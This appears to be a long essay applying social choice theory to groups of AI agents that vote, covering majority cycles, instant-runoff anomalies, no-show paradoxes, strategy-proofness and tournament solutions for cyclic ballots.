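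The last rule looks contrived, but some more sensible rules give up only independence. The group could apply the Borda count to the agents that have rankings, and copy Agent 1 if no agent has one. As long as at least one agent has a ranking, so does the group, and correcting another agent can't change that. (This treats all rankings as equally rational.) However, an agent with a cycle has no influence, even on a pair where its preference is firm.

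I would not read the theorem, therefore, as a reason to leave agents inconsistent.

 A designer who is willing to loosen independence, which Conitzer and colleagues consider unavoidable anyway, can have the other three conditions together.

### How often a correction backfires

The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often things go wrong. For three agents and three options, one can calculate this frequency exactly by assuming that each consistent agent is equally likely to have any of the six rankings, each cyclic agent is equally likely to have either cycle, and the agents are independent. For rankings, this is the "impartial culture" condition, which *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) also uses.

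For three consistent agents, the chance of a majority cycle is 1/18, since 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce one, as counted earlier. A ranking can contain at most two of a cycle's three links, so a majority cycle arises only if each agent's ranking leaves out a different link.

If one agent is cyclic, it votes for every link of its own cycle. The majority has the same cycle if at least one of the other two agents also votes for each link. This happens for 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance of a majority cycle is 1/3. With two cyclic agents, the chance is 1/2. Half the time their cycles run in the same direction and decide the majority, and otherwise their votes cancel out and the third agent's ranking becomes the group's. If all three agents are cyclic, at least two of their cycles must run in the same direction, so the majority always has a cycle.

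Correcting agents one at a time thus lowers the chance of a majority cycle from 1 to 1/2, then to 1/3, then to 1/18, so consistency helps a lot on average. When two agents are already consistent and the third replaces its cycle with a randomly drawn ranking, the change removes a majority cycle in 11 of 36 cases and creates one in 1 of 36.

Even that case is avoidable. Agent 3 in the example reversed two comparisons, but reversing any one is enough to turn a three-option cycle into a ranking. When the other two agents are consistent, a one-comparison correction never creates a majority cycle. The corrected agent still agrees with two links of its old cycle, so any majority cycle has to run in that same direction. The agent's old preferences supported all three links in that direction, so the majority cycle would have existed before the correction. A developer who asks an agent to resolve a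 contradiction could therefore ask it to change as few comparisons as possible, although the correction can still create a majority cycle if another agent is cyclic too.

Even a modest rate of inconsistency in individual agents makes the group less consistent. If each agent independently has a cycle in 5 per cent of three-option decisions, the majority has one in about 9.6 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent if no agent ever does. These figures assume that agents never rank options as equal. According to *The probability of the paradox of voting for weak preference orderings*, majority cycles among three consistent voters are considerably rarer when voters may do so.

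Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because agents in one deployment often run on the same model. Copies of a model with a stable cycle will probably share that cycle, and if they all do, the majority has it too. Correcting each copy separately may not remove the majority's cycle. If three agents share a cycle and each reverses one comparison at random, there is a two-in-nine chance that they all reverse different ones. Each agent is then consistent, but the majority still has the original cycle, which is an example of Condorcet's paradox.

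### Passing the decision to another agent

When an agent contradicts itself, a group can let someone else decide instead of correcting the agent. *The Consistency of Social and Individual Choices* (Sandroni, 2014) constructs such a rule for choices from menus. The usual standard of consistency for these choices, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires an agent that picks T from a menu to also pick T from every smaller menu that includes it. An agent that picks R from all three jobs but T when offered only T and R violates the axiom. Such violations are a realistic worry, because adding a clearly worse portfolio shifted the choices of all twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested.

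Under Sandroni's rule, Agent 1 decides by default. If its choice from a menu contradicts its choice from a smaller menu, Agent 2 decides instead, provided Agent 1 never passed over Agent 2's pick in a smaller menu.

Suppose Agent 1 picks T over R, T over S, and R over S, but picks R from all three jobs. Agent 2 makes the opposite choice from each pair, but picks T from all three. Both agents violate the axiom. Agent 1 decides between any two jobs, since those picks can't contradict a choice from a smaller menu. When all three jobs are available, Agent 1's pick of R contradicts its choice of T over R, so the decision passes to Agent 2, which picks T. The group's choices follow the ranking T over R over S, although neither agent's choices follow any ranking. In *Limits on Power and Rationality*, Katz and Sandroni (2018) stress this possibility as a contrast to the usual pessimism about groups.

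The rule satisfies independence and never produces more violations than Agent 1 would alone. It also preserves a weaker standard of consistency, which forbids an agent from picking T over R when they are the only two options, R from some larger menu, and then T again from an even larger one. Breaking this standard takes at least four options, so with the three jobs in the running example, any pattern of choices meets it, including a cycle.

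The rule helps with agents whose choices depend on the menu, but it does nothing about cycles. Agent 1 decides every two-way choice, so if its preferences are cyclic, the group's are too. Every job then loses one of Agent 1's two-way choices, so no pick by Agent 2 can qualify on the full menu, and Agent 1 decides there too.

It also leaves power very unequal. Sandroni extends the rule to any number of agents, each of which decides in some circumstances, but proves that with four or more options, no delegation rule that meets independence and preserves the weaker standard can give every agent a menu on which it always has the final say. A designer could not, for example, promise one agent the final say on a menu of testing jobs and another the final say on a menu of refactoring jobs. *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions* (Kretz and Puppe, 2025) describes the rules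 in a later paper in this line of work as still "almost" dictatorial, and the description fits this rule too.

### Leaving some pairs undecided

Other solutions change the kind of result the group may return. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) lets the group choose mixtures of options. The group could also decline to compare some options, so that its preferences need to be transitive but not complete.

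*Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) considers rules that decide each pair of options separately, adopt every preference that all agents share, and adopt none that no agent holds. It shows that such a rule must be an oligarchy if it always turns transitive individual preferences over three or more options into a transitive group preference. In an oligarchy, the group prefers one option to another exactly when every member of a fixed set of agents does. Each member can block a group preference, but none can impose one unless it is the only member.

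This happens because the overlap of any two winning sets of agents must also be a winning set. Suppose one set can make the group prefer T to R, and another can make it prefer R to S. Transitivity then requires the group to prefer T to S, even if only the agents in both sets have that preference. Majority voting violates this requirement, because Agents 1 and 2 can win together, as can Agents 2 and 3, but Agent 2 can't win alone. The agents who belong to every winning set are the oligarchs. If the group must also have a verdict on every pair, then whenever a set of agents can't win, the rest must be able to, which reduces the oligarchy to a single dictator.

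The theorem concerns agents with transitive preferences, but oligarchies also handle cyclic ones fairly well. The group prefers one option to another only if every oligarch does, so one oligarch with a ranking is enough to keep the group free of cycles. The group might still prefer T to R and R to S without having a preference between T and S. It must leave such pairs undecided, because if it treats them as ties, as in the unanimity rule that Miller and Rachmilevitch discuss, monotonicity in rationality fails again. In the opening example, the three agents agree on no pair at first, so all three jobs tie, which is a ranking. If Agent 3 then corrects its preferences to T over S over R, everyone prefers T to R while S still ties with both, and the group's preferences are no longer transitive.

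An oligarchy is often indecisive. If all three agents are oligarchs and have independent random rankings, they agree on a given pair only a quarter of the time, and they share a first choice among three jobs in one case out of nine. Kretz and Puppe reach a similar result for rules that decide separately whether each option on a menu is acceptable. If such a rule treats all agents and options alike and must always accept something, then with three agents it may use majority voting on pairs, but on a menu of three jobs it must accept every job that at least one agent picks. When the agents pick three different jobs, the rule accepts all three and leaves the choice open.

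A deployment that uses such a rule needs a default, such as continuing with the current job, for undecided cases. The default favours whichever agent likes it best, since that agent can keep it in place by withholding agreement.

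## Can an option lose because agents come to like it more?

An agent can change its preferences without becoming more or less consistent. For example, it may rank the tests higher than it did last week because a developer retrained it or edited its instructions, or because another agent persuaded it. Support monotonicity guarantees that if the tests were already winning, this change won't make them lose, provided the agents keep the other options in the same order. It doesn't guarantee that the change will help the tests win. Some common voting rules violate support monotonicity even when every agent submits a proper ranking, as all the agents in this section do.

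### Seventeen agents and a runoff

Alaska and Maine use instant-runoff voting, in which each ballot first counts for its top option. If no option has more than half the votes, the one with the fewest drops out, and its votes pass to the next remaining option on each ballot. This repeats until one option has a majority.

Suppose 17 agents choose between running the tests (T), refactoring (R) and shipping the feature (S). Six rank T, R, S from best to worst, five rank S, T, R, four rank R, S, T, and two rank R, T, S. The last two agents then read a bug report and move T to the top of their rankings.

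| Votes | T | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, first round | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Before, second round | 11 | 6 | out |
| After, first round | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| After, second round | 8 | out | 9 |

T wins before the bug report, but S wins after it. A majority preferred S to T both times, by nine to eight. Before the report, S was eliminated first, so it never faced T in the final round. After the report, the two converts' votes moved from R to T, so R was eliminated first and T lost to S.

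Nicholas Miller's *Closeness Matters* (2012) gives the exact conditions for this in a large electorate with three options. The option that came last in the first round must beat the winner head to head and have more than a quarter of the first choices. It needs more than a quarter because the winner must take enough votes from the runner-up to push it into last place, but not so many that the winner reaches a majority. In the example, T loses only if it gains exactly two votes. With one, R and S tie for last place, and with three, T has a majority, with nine of the 17 votes.

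With three options and no ties, the smallest group in which an option can lose because agents come to like it more has seventeen agents. If a fixed order breaks ties, seven agents are enough. This can't happen when three agents choose between three jobs.

### Why other rules pass

*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) lists several rules under which an option never loses because agents rank it higher. One is plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins. Moving T up a ballot never lowers T's total or raises another option's. In the Borda count, T gains a point for every option it passes, and that option loses one. In the example, T leads R by 19 points to 18 before the bug report and by 21 to 16 after it.

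Three more rules on the list use pairwise majorities. When T moves up on a ballot, its majority margins improve, and the margins between the other options don't change.

- Copeland's method picks the option with the best record of pairwise wins minus losses. T's record can only improve, and its rivals' records can only get worse.
- Ranked pairs goes through the majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest, and adopts each one unless it would complete a cycle. In the example, it adopts R over S (margin 7) and T over R (margin 5), and skips S over T (margin 1), so T wins. More support for T moves its victories up the list and its defeats down, so any defeat that the rule skipped before, it still skips.
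- The Schulze method compares two options by the strongest chain of majority preferences leading from one to the other, where a chain is only as strong as its smallest margin. More support for T can't weaken a chain that starts at T or strengthen one that ends there.

Elimination in rounds is different because each round also determines which option T faces next. Miller credits a 1973 result by Smith with showing that rules with runoffs have this problem regardless of the details of the count. An orchestration script that asks agents to vote on several proposals, discards the weakest and repeats the vote would be vulnerable to the same problem, though its developers may not think of it as an election.

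### How often it happens

How often this happens depends heavily on how close the vote is. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, examined 182 instant-runoff elections in which no candidate had a first-round majority. In 1.6 per cent of them, the winner could have lost by gaining support, and in 1.1 per cent a losing candidate could have won with less support.

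One of these was Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022. Nick Begich was eliminated with 53,810 first choices against 58,974 for Sarah Palin, and Mary Peltola then beat Palin. If 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had put Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated instead, and Begich would have beaten Peltola.

In *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, the same researchers, McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), examined 1,079 Scottish local elections, most of which filled several seats by a related method. They found an anomaly of some kind in 62. *Candidate Monotonicity and Proportionality for Lotteries and Non-Resolute Rules* (Peters, 2024) reports that in 23 of those, a winner could have lost by gaining support.

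Simulations usually give higher rates. Miller cites one in which every voter is equally likely to have any of the six rankings, as in the calculations about majority cycles above. In about 12 per cent of its large three-candidate elections, the winner could have lost by gaining support, and in about 5 per cent, a loser could have won by losing support. With a different model of voters, *The Australian Vote* (2025) puts the first figure at 2.1 per cent. Ornstein and Norman (2014), in *Frequency of monotonicity failure under Instant Runoff Voting*, estimate that it is at least 15 per cent in competitive elections.

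Miller's own data explain most of the disagreement. In his random samples, the risk is zero until the last-placed candidate has a quarter of the first choices. It then jumps to between 10 and 15 per cent, and reaches about 45 per cent when the three candidates are almost level. He also took 2,642 contests from English general elections and filled in the voters' second choices from surveys. Only 1 or 2 per cent of these contests were vulnerable, but 95 per cent of the contests weren't competitive. Among the very closest, around half were vulnerable.

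A compromise option increases this risk. Miller shows that if no voter ranks the compromise last, the winner could lose by gaining support whenever the compromise is eliminated in the first round with more than a quarter of the first choices.

Agents that share a model may often agree, and then the voting rule hardly matters. But a deployment that calls a vote only when its agents disagree excludes these easy cases, so I expect its rate of such failures to be closer to the rate in Miller's competitive elections than to the rate in real politics.

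Researchers also disagree about whether the failure matters. The working paper *Anomalies of Instant Runoff Voting* calls it "a minor nuisance", because voters would find it hard to predict and exploit. Graham-Squire and McCune likewise doubt that anyone would try to exploit it. Fox and Bruyns reply that it could happen by accident, since debates, endorsements and scandals change rankings in every campaign and any of them could trigger it.

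Their reply fits AI agents well, because developers deliberately change agents' preferences and then observe what the group does. Suppose a developer retrains two of the 17 agents to care more about reliability, and the group stops testing and ships the feature. The retraining worked, but the voting rule reversed its effect, so the developer could easily conclude that it had failed. Miller points out that voters seldom notice these failures, because seeing them requires comparing two sets of ballots. A developer who has kept the old ballots can make that comparison by restoring the retrained agents' old rankings and recounting.

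### When an agent does better by not voting

Agents also miss votes, for example when they time out or return a ballot that the script can't read. A rule satisfies participation if no agent ever gets a worse result by voting than by staying away. A violation is called a no-show paradox.

Instant-runoff voting can also give agents a better result if they don't vote. After the bug report, eight of the 17 agents rank T first, R second and S last, and S wins. If five of them hadn't voted, T would have dropped out with three votes, and R would have beaten S by seven to five. In Alaska, 5,400 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last could have elected Begich by staying at home. That was the only no-show paradox among the 182 US elections. The paradox may be far more common when many options lie on a single scale, such as from cautious to ambitious. *The No-show Paradox in Single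 Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (2026) reports simulations with eight to ten options in which the likelihood of a paradox for some group of voters could exceed 95 per cent.

Plurality and the Borda count satisfy participation, because an extra ballot never helps an option relative to one that the ballot ranks higher. The pairwise rules can violate participation. In 1988, the economist Hervé Moulin proved that with four or more options, every rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists violates participation. His proof needed 25 voters.

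In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) found the exact number by computer. They wrote the two requirements as a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that finds a way to make a formula true or proves that none exists. No such rule exists with 12 or more voters. For four options and up to 11 voters, the solver produced one as a table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible sets of majority margins.

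The impossibility proof that came out of this search is short enough to check by hand. Add a fourth job, writing documentation (D), and start with ten agents:

- two rank T, R, D, S;
- three rank R, D, S, T;
- three rank S, T, R, D;
- two rank D, S, T, R.

Suppose a rule satisfies participation, always elects Condorcet winners, and picks T or R here. (If it picks S or D, the same argument applies with T and D swapped and R and S swapped throughout.) Two agents that rank T, R, S, D then join. By participation, joining can't give them an outcome they like less, so the winner is still T or R.

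Suppose T wins. If two of the agents that rank T last then leave, T must still win, because otherwise they would have done better by staying away. An agent that ranks T, S, D, R then joins, and T must win again, since this agent likes T best. But S now beats each of the other jobs by six votes to five, so the rule has failed to choose a Condorcet winner.

Now suppose R wins. If one of the agents that rank R last leaves, R must still win. Two agents that rank S, T, R, D then leave, and the winner must now be R or D, because those agents would have preferred S or T to R. If the winner is R and two agents that rank R, T, D, S join, R must still win, but T is now the Condorcet winner. If the winner is D, and one agent that ranks T, R, S, D leaves and three that rank D, S, R, T join, D must still win, but R is the Condorcet winner. Every case ends in a contradiction, and the group never has more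 than 12 members.

Most deployments have fewer than 12 agents voting on any one thing, but familiar voting rules can fail participation even with so few voters. Maximin picks the option whose worst majority margin is least bad. Brandt and colleagues show that with four options, it can fail participation with seven or more voters, under any tie-breaking rule. Kemeny's rule finds the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise comparisons as possible and picks its top option. It can fail with only four voters. Moulin showed that with three options, maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation for any number of voters.

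Because of this paradox, adding an agent to a deployment can lead to a result that agent likes less. A developer who runs extra copies of a cautious agent to give caution more weight may get a less cautious decision. The paradox also makes a missing ballot hard to interpret, since an agent that timed out may have got a better result than it would have by answering.

### Changes lower down the ballot

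Support monotonicity covers only changes in which the winner rises and the other options keep their order. Retraining rarely changes rankings in only this way. Maskin monotonicity, named after the economist Eric Maskin, covers many more changes. It requires that if T wins, it still wins after the agents revise their rankings, as long as no option overtakes T on any ballot. The agents may change the order of the options above T and the order of those below it.

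None of the rules discussed so far meets this requirement. On the original 17 ballots, T wins by the Borda count, ranked pairs and the Schulze method. Suppose the six agents that rank T first swap R and S, the two jobs below it. No job has overtaken T on any ballot, but S gains six points and beats T in the Borda count by 20 to 19. S also becomes the Condorcet winner, so ranked pairs and Schulze switch to S as well. For instant-runoff voting, suppose instead that the four agents that rank R, S, T swap their top two. S then has nine of the 17 first choices and wins outright.

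Under three of these rules, an agent that wants to ship the feature can therefore win by convincing the supporters of testing that shipping is better than refactoring, a comparison they may hardly care about. It doesn't need to convince anyone that shipping is better than testing. A new system prompt could have the same effect by accident. Trhlik and colleagues found that models' choices shift with the task they are doing. Such a shift can change the result even if it only affects how agents rank the losing options.

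A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can ever get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking. Klaus and Bochet, in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, summarise the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem of 1977 as establishing that strategy-proofness is equivalent to Maskin monotonicity. For rules that pick a single winner and accept every strict ranking, the argument takes only a few steps.

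Suppose T wins under a strategy-proof rule. One agent then changes its ranking without any option overtaking T, and S wins instead. The agent must have preferred T to S under its old ranking, or it could have gained by submitting the new one. Since S has not overtaken T, the agent still prefers T to S. But then it can gain by submitting the old ranking, which a strategy-proof rule does not allow.

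For the other direction, suppose a rule is Maskin monotonic but an agent gets T by being honest and S, which it prefers, by lying. If the agent instead ranks S first and T second, T must win, because no option has moved above T compared with the honest ballot. But S must also win, because no option has moved above S compared with the lie. Only one option can win, so this is a contradiction, and no agent can gain by lying.

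The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if there are at least three options, each of them can win, and agents may submit any ranking, then the only strategy-proof rule that always picks a single option is dictatorship. This result is closely related to Arrow's theorem, and *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) proves both with a single argument.

Such a lie could change the Borda result on the original 17 ballots, where T leads R by one point. If the two agents that rank R, T, S move T to the bottom, T falls to 17 points and R, their first choice, wins with 18. In instant-runoff voting, agents can even help their favorite by ranking another option above it. S wins after the bug report, but if two of T's eight supporters falsely rank R first, T wins instead.

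To tell lies like these, a voter has to know roughly how the others will vote. People in a large election seldom know this, which is why Graham-Squire and McCune think such tactics are impractical. Agents in a deployment may be able to find out by reading one another's ballots in a shared log, or by simulating colleagues that run on the same model. Keeping ballots secret until the count would stop agents from reading them, but not from simulating one another.

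There is an exception when the options lie on a line, such as the number of test runs before each release, and every agent prefers numbers closer to its own ideal. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* presents a family of strategy-proof rules for this case. The simplest picks the median of the agents' ideals. An agent that wants more runs than the median can't raise the result by exaggerating, because reporting a higher ideal leaves the median unchanged. The exception doesn't cover a choice between tests, refactoring and a feature, because those options don't lie on a line.

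### Which rule to use

Since no rule but dictatorship can satisfy Maskin monotonicity in general, the practical choice is among the other properties. Instant-runoff voting has none of those in the table, so it is hard to recommend for agents whose preferences a developer keeps adjusting. The Borda count suits a group whose membership changes often, but it can pass over a Condorcet winner and was easy to manipulate in the example. For three options, maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and satisfies support monotonicity and participation, so it seems the best default for a choice like T, R or S.

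| Rule | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Support monotonicity | Participation with four or more options | Maskin monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borda count | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instant-runoff voting | No | No | No | No |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
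| Dictatorship | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Properties of voting rules when every agent submits a complete ranking without ties, a fixed order breaks any tie in the result, and the number of agents is unlimited.*

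## What can be done with a ballot that contains a cycle?

Most voting rules expect rankings, and an agent may not have one to submit. In the earlier example, Agent 1 ranks T, R, S from best to worst, Agent 2 ranks S, T, R, and Agent 3 prefers T to S, S to R, and R to T. A deployment could discard Agent 3's ballot, but then an agent would lose its vote over a single stray answer. It could instead repair the ballot, count the comparisons as they stand, or work out which jobs the ballot supports and count those.

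### Repairing the ballot

Reversing any one of Agent 3's comparisons turns its ballot into a ranking.

| Preference reversed | Agent 3's new ranking | Majority ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| R over T | T, S, R | T, S, R | T |
| S over R | R, T, S | T, R, S | T |
| T over S | S, R, T | S, T, R | S |

The Borda count picks the same winner as the majority in each case. All three repairs are as small as possible, but they produce different winners, so whoever makes the repair chooses between T and S. A developer who wants the feature shipped only has to "fix" Agent 3's preference for T over S.

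With more options, one repair sometimes needs fewer reversals than any other. Suppose there is a fourth job, writing documentation (D), and an agent has the ranking T, R, S, D except that it prefers D to T. Reversing that preference restores the ranking, and no other single reversal produces one. Slater's rule always makes the smallest repair. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, reports that deciding whether a given option comes first in one of the smallest repairs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every long list. That hardly matters for a handful of jobs, because a computer can try every ranking. The more serious objection is that the smallest repair may be the wrong one, since the preference it reverses, D over T, may be the one the agent thought hardest about.

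How firmly the agent holds each preference is a better guide, and win rates like those Chawla and colleagues collected measure this. If Agent 3 picks R over T in 55 per cent of runs and makes each of its other two choices in 90 per cent, reversing R over T is the easiest repair to defend. But if an agent works from several rankings at once, there is no single true ranking for a repair to recover.

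### Keeping only the undisputed comparisons

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, assumes that a decision maker has a true ranking and that cycles come from mistakes. The method discards suspect comparisons instead of correcting them. Leaving ties aside, it discards a preference for x over y if the agent also prefers y to some z and that z to x. The remaining comparisons, called the transitive core, never form a cycle, but they may leave some pairs undecided.

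Nishimura proved that this is the only method that meets six conditions for every complete set of comparisons:

- It infers no preference that the agent's choices don't show.
- It keeps every preference that is not part of a cycle.
- It treats all options alike.
- If the agent reverses all its comparisons, the inferred preferences reverse too.
- A preference that survives on a long list also survives on any shorter list containing both options.
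- A preference that survives when each third option is considered separately survives on the full list.

None of Agent 3's preferences survive. It prefers T to S, but its preferences for S over R and R over T call that into question, and the same goes for the other two pairs. No method that treats the jobs alike could do better. The ballot stays the same if T replaces S, S replaces R, and R replaces T, so such a method must keep either all three preferences, which leaves the cycle in place, or none. Any repair that produces a ranking must therefore rely on information from outside the ballot or on an arbitrary choice.

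Agent 3 in effect abstains. The other two both prefer T to R but disagree about how to rank T and S, so majority voting can't choose between those options.

On the four-job ballot, the core keeps only one of the six comparisons, R over S. Nishimura gives a general version of this example, a ranking of any length in which the last option beats the first. The core keeps only the comparisons among the options in between, or 28 of 45 when there are ten options. This is sensible caution about what the agent really prefers, but it is awkward in an election because the top option gets no support from the ballot, even though it beats eight of its nine rivals in the ten-option case.

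### Counting the comparisons as they stand

Pairwise majority voting doesn't require rankings. Endriss and Grandi define it for any directed graphs, including cyclic ballots. In the running example, T beats both R and S by two votes to one, so T is the Condorcet winner and the cyclic ballot doesn't need to be repaired.

Copeland's method, ranked pairs, the Schulze method and maximin also use only the majority results, so they work with cyclic ballots. They still satisfy support monotonicity, and maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order still satisfies participation when there are three options.

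A rule based on majorities already has to handle every group result that cyclic ballots can produce. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (2020) uses a theorem that McGarvey published in 1953 to show that every tournament is the majority result of some odd number of voters with consistent rankings. Cyclic ballots can still make cyclic group results more common. The number of consistent voters required also grows with the number of options, so three agents with a long list of jobs can reach some results only if their ballots may be cyclic.

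A group can also count individual wins, giving an option one point each time an agent prefers it to another. T then gets four points, S three and R two. For rankings, this is the Borda count. Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, compare it to a league table in which each ballot is a round where every player meets every other. They proved that, when ballots may be cyclic, counting wins is the only way to rank the options that meets four conditions:

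- Neutrality: the names of the options make no difference.
- Monotonicity: if T ranks at least as high as S and an agent then comes to prefer T to R, T ranks strictly above S.
- Consistency: if two groups of agents both rank T at least as high as S, the combined group does too, and it ranks T strictly higher if either group did.
- Cancellation: if the agents split evenly on every pair, all options tie.

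Majority voting and counting wins give Agent 3's ballot very different weight. When wins are counted, the ballot's cycle gives each job one point, so T leads S by one point with or without the ballot. In the majority vote, Agent 3 breaks the ties between T and S and between S and R. If Agent 3 reliably picks T whenever only T and S are on offer, the majority vote uses a firm opinion that counting wins cancels out. But if its answers were mostly random, noise decides two of the three comparisons.

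### When the group's result is cyclic too

A majority vote may itself end in a cycle, and the group needs a way to choose from it. A tournament solution is a function that selects one or more options from every tournament and treats all options alike. It has to select all three options in a three-option cycle, because of the same symmetry that left Agent 3 with an empty core. Tournament solutions can differ usefully only when there are at least four options.

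Suppose three agents rank the four jobs T, R, S, D; R, S, D, T; and D, T, R, S. The majority prefers T to R and S, R to S and D, S to D, and D to T. These are exactly the comparisons on the single four-job ballot above, although every agent now has a ranking. Three common solutions give three different answers:

- The top cycle is the smallest set of options that all beat every option outside the set. Here it contains all four jobs, since T beats R, R beats S, S beats D, and D beats T.
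- The Copeland set contains the options with the most pairwise wins, which are T and R with two each.
- The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. An option covers another if it beats it and also beats everything the other beats. R covers S, because S beats only D and R beats both. T, R and D remain.

Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein also describe narrower solutions. One, the Markov set, can be explained with a table-tennis club where the winner stays on and plays a random opponent in each round. In the long run, T would be the current winner 40 per cent of the time, R 30 per cent, D 20 per cent and S 10 per cent, so this method selects only T.

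All three agents rank R above S, so a group that picks S from the top cycle overrides a unanimous preference. Brandt and colleagues explain that this can't happen with the uncovered set when the agents have rankings, and that any tournament solution that always avoids it must choose from within the uncovered set. The top cycle has a different advantage. Brandt and Lederer proved in *Characterizing the top cycle via strategyproofness* (2023) that, under mild conditions, it is the only strategy-proof rule for selecting sets of options that allows every option to win. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers only rules that always pick a single option. The theorem applies again once a fixed order breaks the tie inside the top cycle.

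### Approving the best options on each ballot

Yang (2017), in *Approval Voting with Intransitive Preferences*, applies tournament solutions to individual ballots. Each option that the solution selects from a ballot receives one approval, and the option with the most approvals wins. The agents only submit comparisons, and a script can compute the winner. Yang also considers ballots submitted by teams, which may be cyclic when three teammates' rankings form Condorcet's paradox.

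With any of the three solutions, an agent whose ballot is a ranking approves only its top option. If all agents are consistent, the rule is therefore plurality voting, which can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. In the running example, Agent 1 approves T, Agent 2 approves S, and Agent 3 approves everything. T and S tie with two approvals each, and R has one.

These rules are closely related to the repairs above. The Copeland set contains the options that need the fewest reversals to beat all the others, which are all the favourites that a smallest repair could produce if the rest of the ballot may stay cyclic. On a ballot without ties, one option covers another exactly when the transitive core ranks the first above the second, so the uncovered set contains the options that the core ranks below no other. Approving several options means the group doesn't have to choose one repair.

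### When support for an option helps its rival

For an approval rule of this kind to satisfy support monotonicity, it isn't enough that an approved option stays approved when an agent comes to like it more. The same change must not help a rival more. Yang introduces two conditions on the tournament solution:

- Exclusive monotonicity: if an approved option rises on a ballot, it stays approved and no other option becomes approved.
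- Exclusive negative monotonicity: if an option without approval rises and the change gives some other option an approval, the option that rose gets one too.

Yang proved that, for any tournament solution that selects the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one, these conditions are necessary and sufficient. Together they ensure that a rising option never loses an approval, and that it gains one on every ballot where a rival does, so no rival can overtake it. If a solution violates either condition, one can add ballots until the rising option and the rival are tied, and raising the option then makes the rival win.

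The top cycle meets both conditions. Suppose D rises on a ballot. If D was already in the top cycle, its members still beat everything outside, so no other option can enter. If D was outside and still beats no member, the top cycle stays the same. If D now beats a member, a chain of preferences leads from D through that member to every other option, so D enters the top cycle.

The four-job ballot shows how the other two solutions fail. For the Copeland version, suppose Agent 1 ranks T, R, S, D, Agent 2 puts R first, and Agent 3 puts D first. T, R and D tie with one approval each. Agent 1 then comes to prefer D to T, which gives it the four-job cycle. Its ballot now counts as approving T and R, so R wins alone with two approvals, and D is no longer a joint winner even though the only change was that Agent 1 moved D above T.

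For the uncovered-set version, suppose Agent 1 starts with the four-job cycle and so approves T, R and D. Two other agents put S first and a fourth puts D first, so S and D tie with two approvals each. Agent 1 then switches to preferring D to R. Because R no longer beats D, it no longer covers S, so S becomes uncovered and gains Agent 1's approval. D keeps Agent 1's approval but now loses to S by three to two.

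With the same ballot, the Copeland and uncovered-set versions also violate Pareto optimality, which here means that if every agent prefers one option to another, the less preferred option can win only if the other one wins too. Suppose every agent submits the four-job cycle. They all prefer D to T, but the Copeland version elects T and R and leaves D out. They all prefer S to D, but the uncovered-set version elects D and leaves S out.

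The top-cycle version avoids this, because an option outside the top cycle loses to everything inside it. If a ballot approves T and prefers D to T, it must also approve D, so D gets at least as many approvals as T. But this guarantee is weak, because when every agent submits this ballot, all four jobs tie, and a random tie-break may pick T although everyone prefers D.

When group results are built from rankings, the uncovered set respects unanimous preferences, while the top cycle can fail to. This guarantee depends on transitivity. If every agent has a ranking and prefers R to S, then every agent that prefers S to D also prefers R to D, so R beats whatever S beats and therefore covers S. Agents with cyclic preferences may prefer R to S and S to D but not R to D, so the argument fails for them.

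### How hard these rules are to manipulate

Yang also examined how hard it is to compute a successful manipulation. Under all three versions, it is NP-hard to work out which votes to add or remove to make a chosen option win, whereas this is easy under plurality voting. It is easy to work out which votes to add or remove to make an option lose. Working out which options to add or remove is hard for either goal. If the manipulator can reverse individual comparisons on the ballots, the top-cycle version is easy to manipulate for either goal. The Copeland version is NP-hard to manipulate in favour of an option but easy to manipulate against one, and the uncovered-set version is hard to manipulate for either goal.

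In a deployment, someone could add votes by starting more copies of an agent. The hardness results offer little protection against this when the group is small, since they concern the worst cases of elections of unlimited size. A ballot on four jobs has only 64 possible forms, so a computer can check all 262,144 combinations of three such ballots almost instantly.

### When a ballot approves everything

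The top-cycle version is easy to manipulate because reversing a single comparison can bring any option into a ballot's top cycle. An accidental reversal can do the same. For example, an agent that ranks T, R, S, D votes for T alone. If it mistakenly picks D over T, its ballot approves all four jobs, which has the same effect on the result as not voting. The Copeland version would still approve only T and R. A mistake about two lower jobs does no harm under any version, because T still beats every other job and remains the only one approved.

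A ballot is more likely to lose its effect when there are more options. If an agent answered every question at random, its top cycle would contain all the options in 25 per cent of cases with three options, 37.5 per cent with four, 53 per cent with five and 80 per cent with seven. Actual models are far more consistent, so these figures show how the problem grows with the number of options rather than how often it occurs.

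Suksompong's *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice* reports that the top cycle and the uncovered set are both unlikely to exclude anything from a large random tournament. Part of this is unavoidable for the top cycle because it is stable, meaning that it selects the same set from two overlapping lists exactly when it selects that set from the combined list. Every stable solution must select at least half of the options on average.

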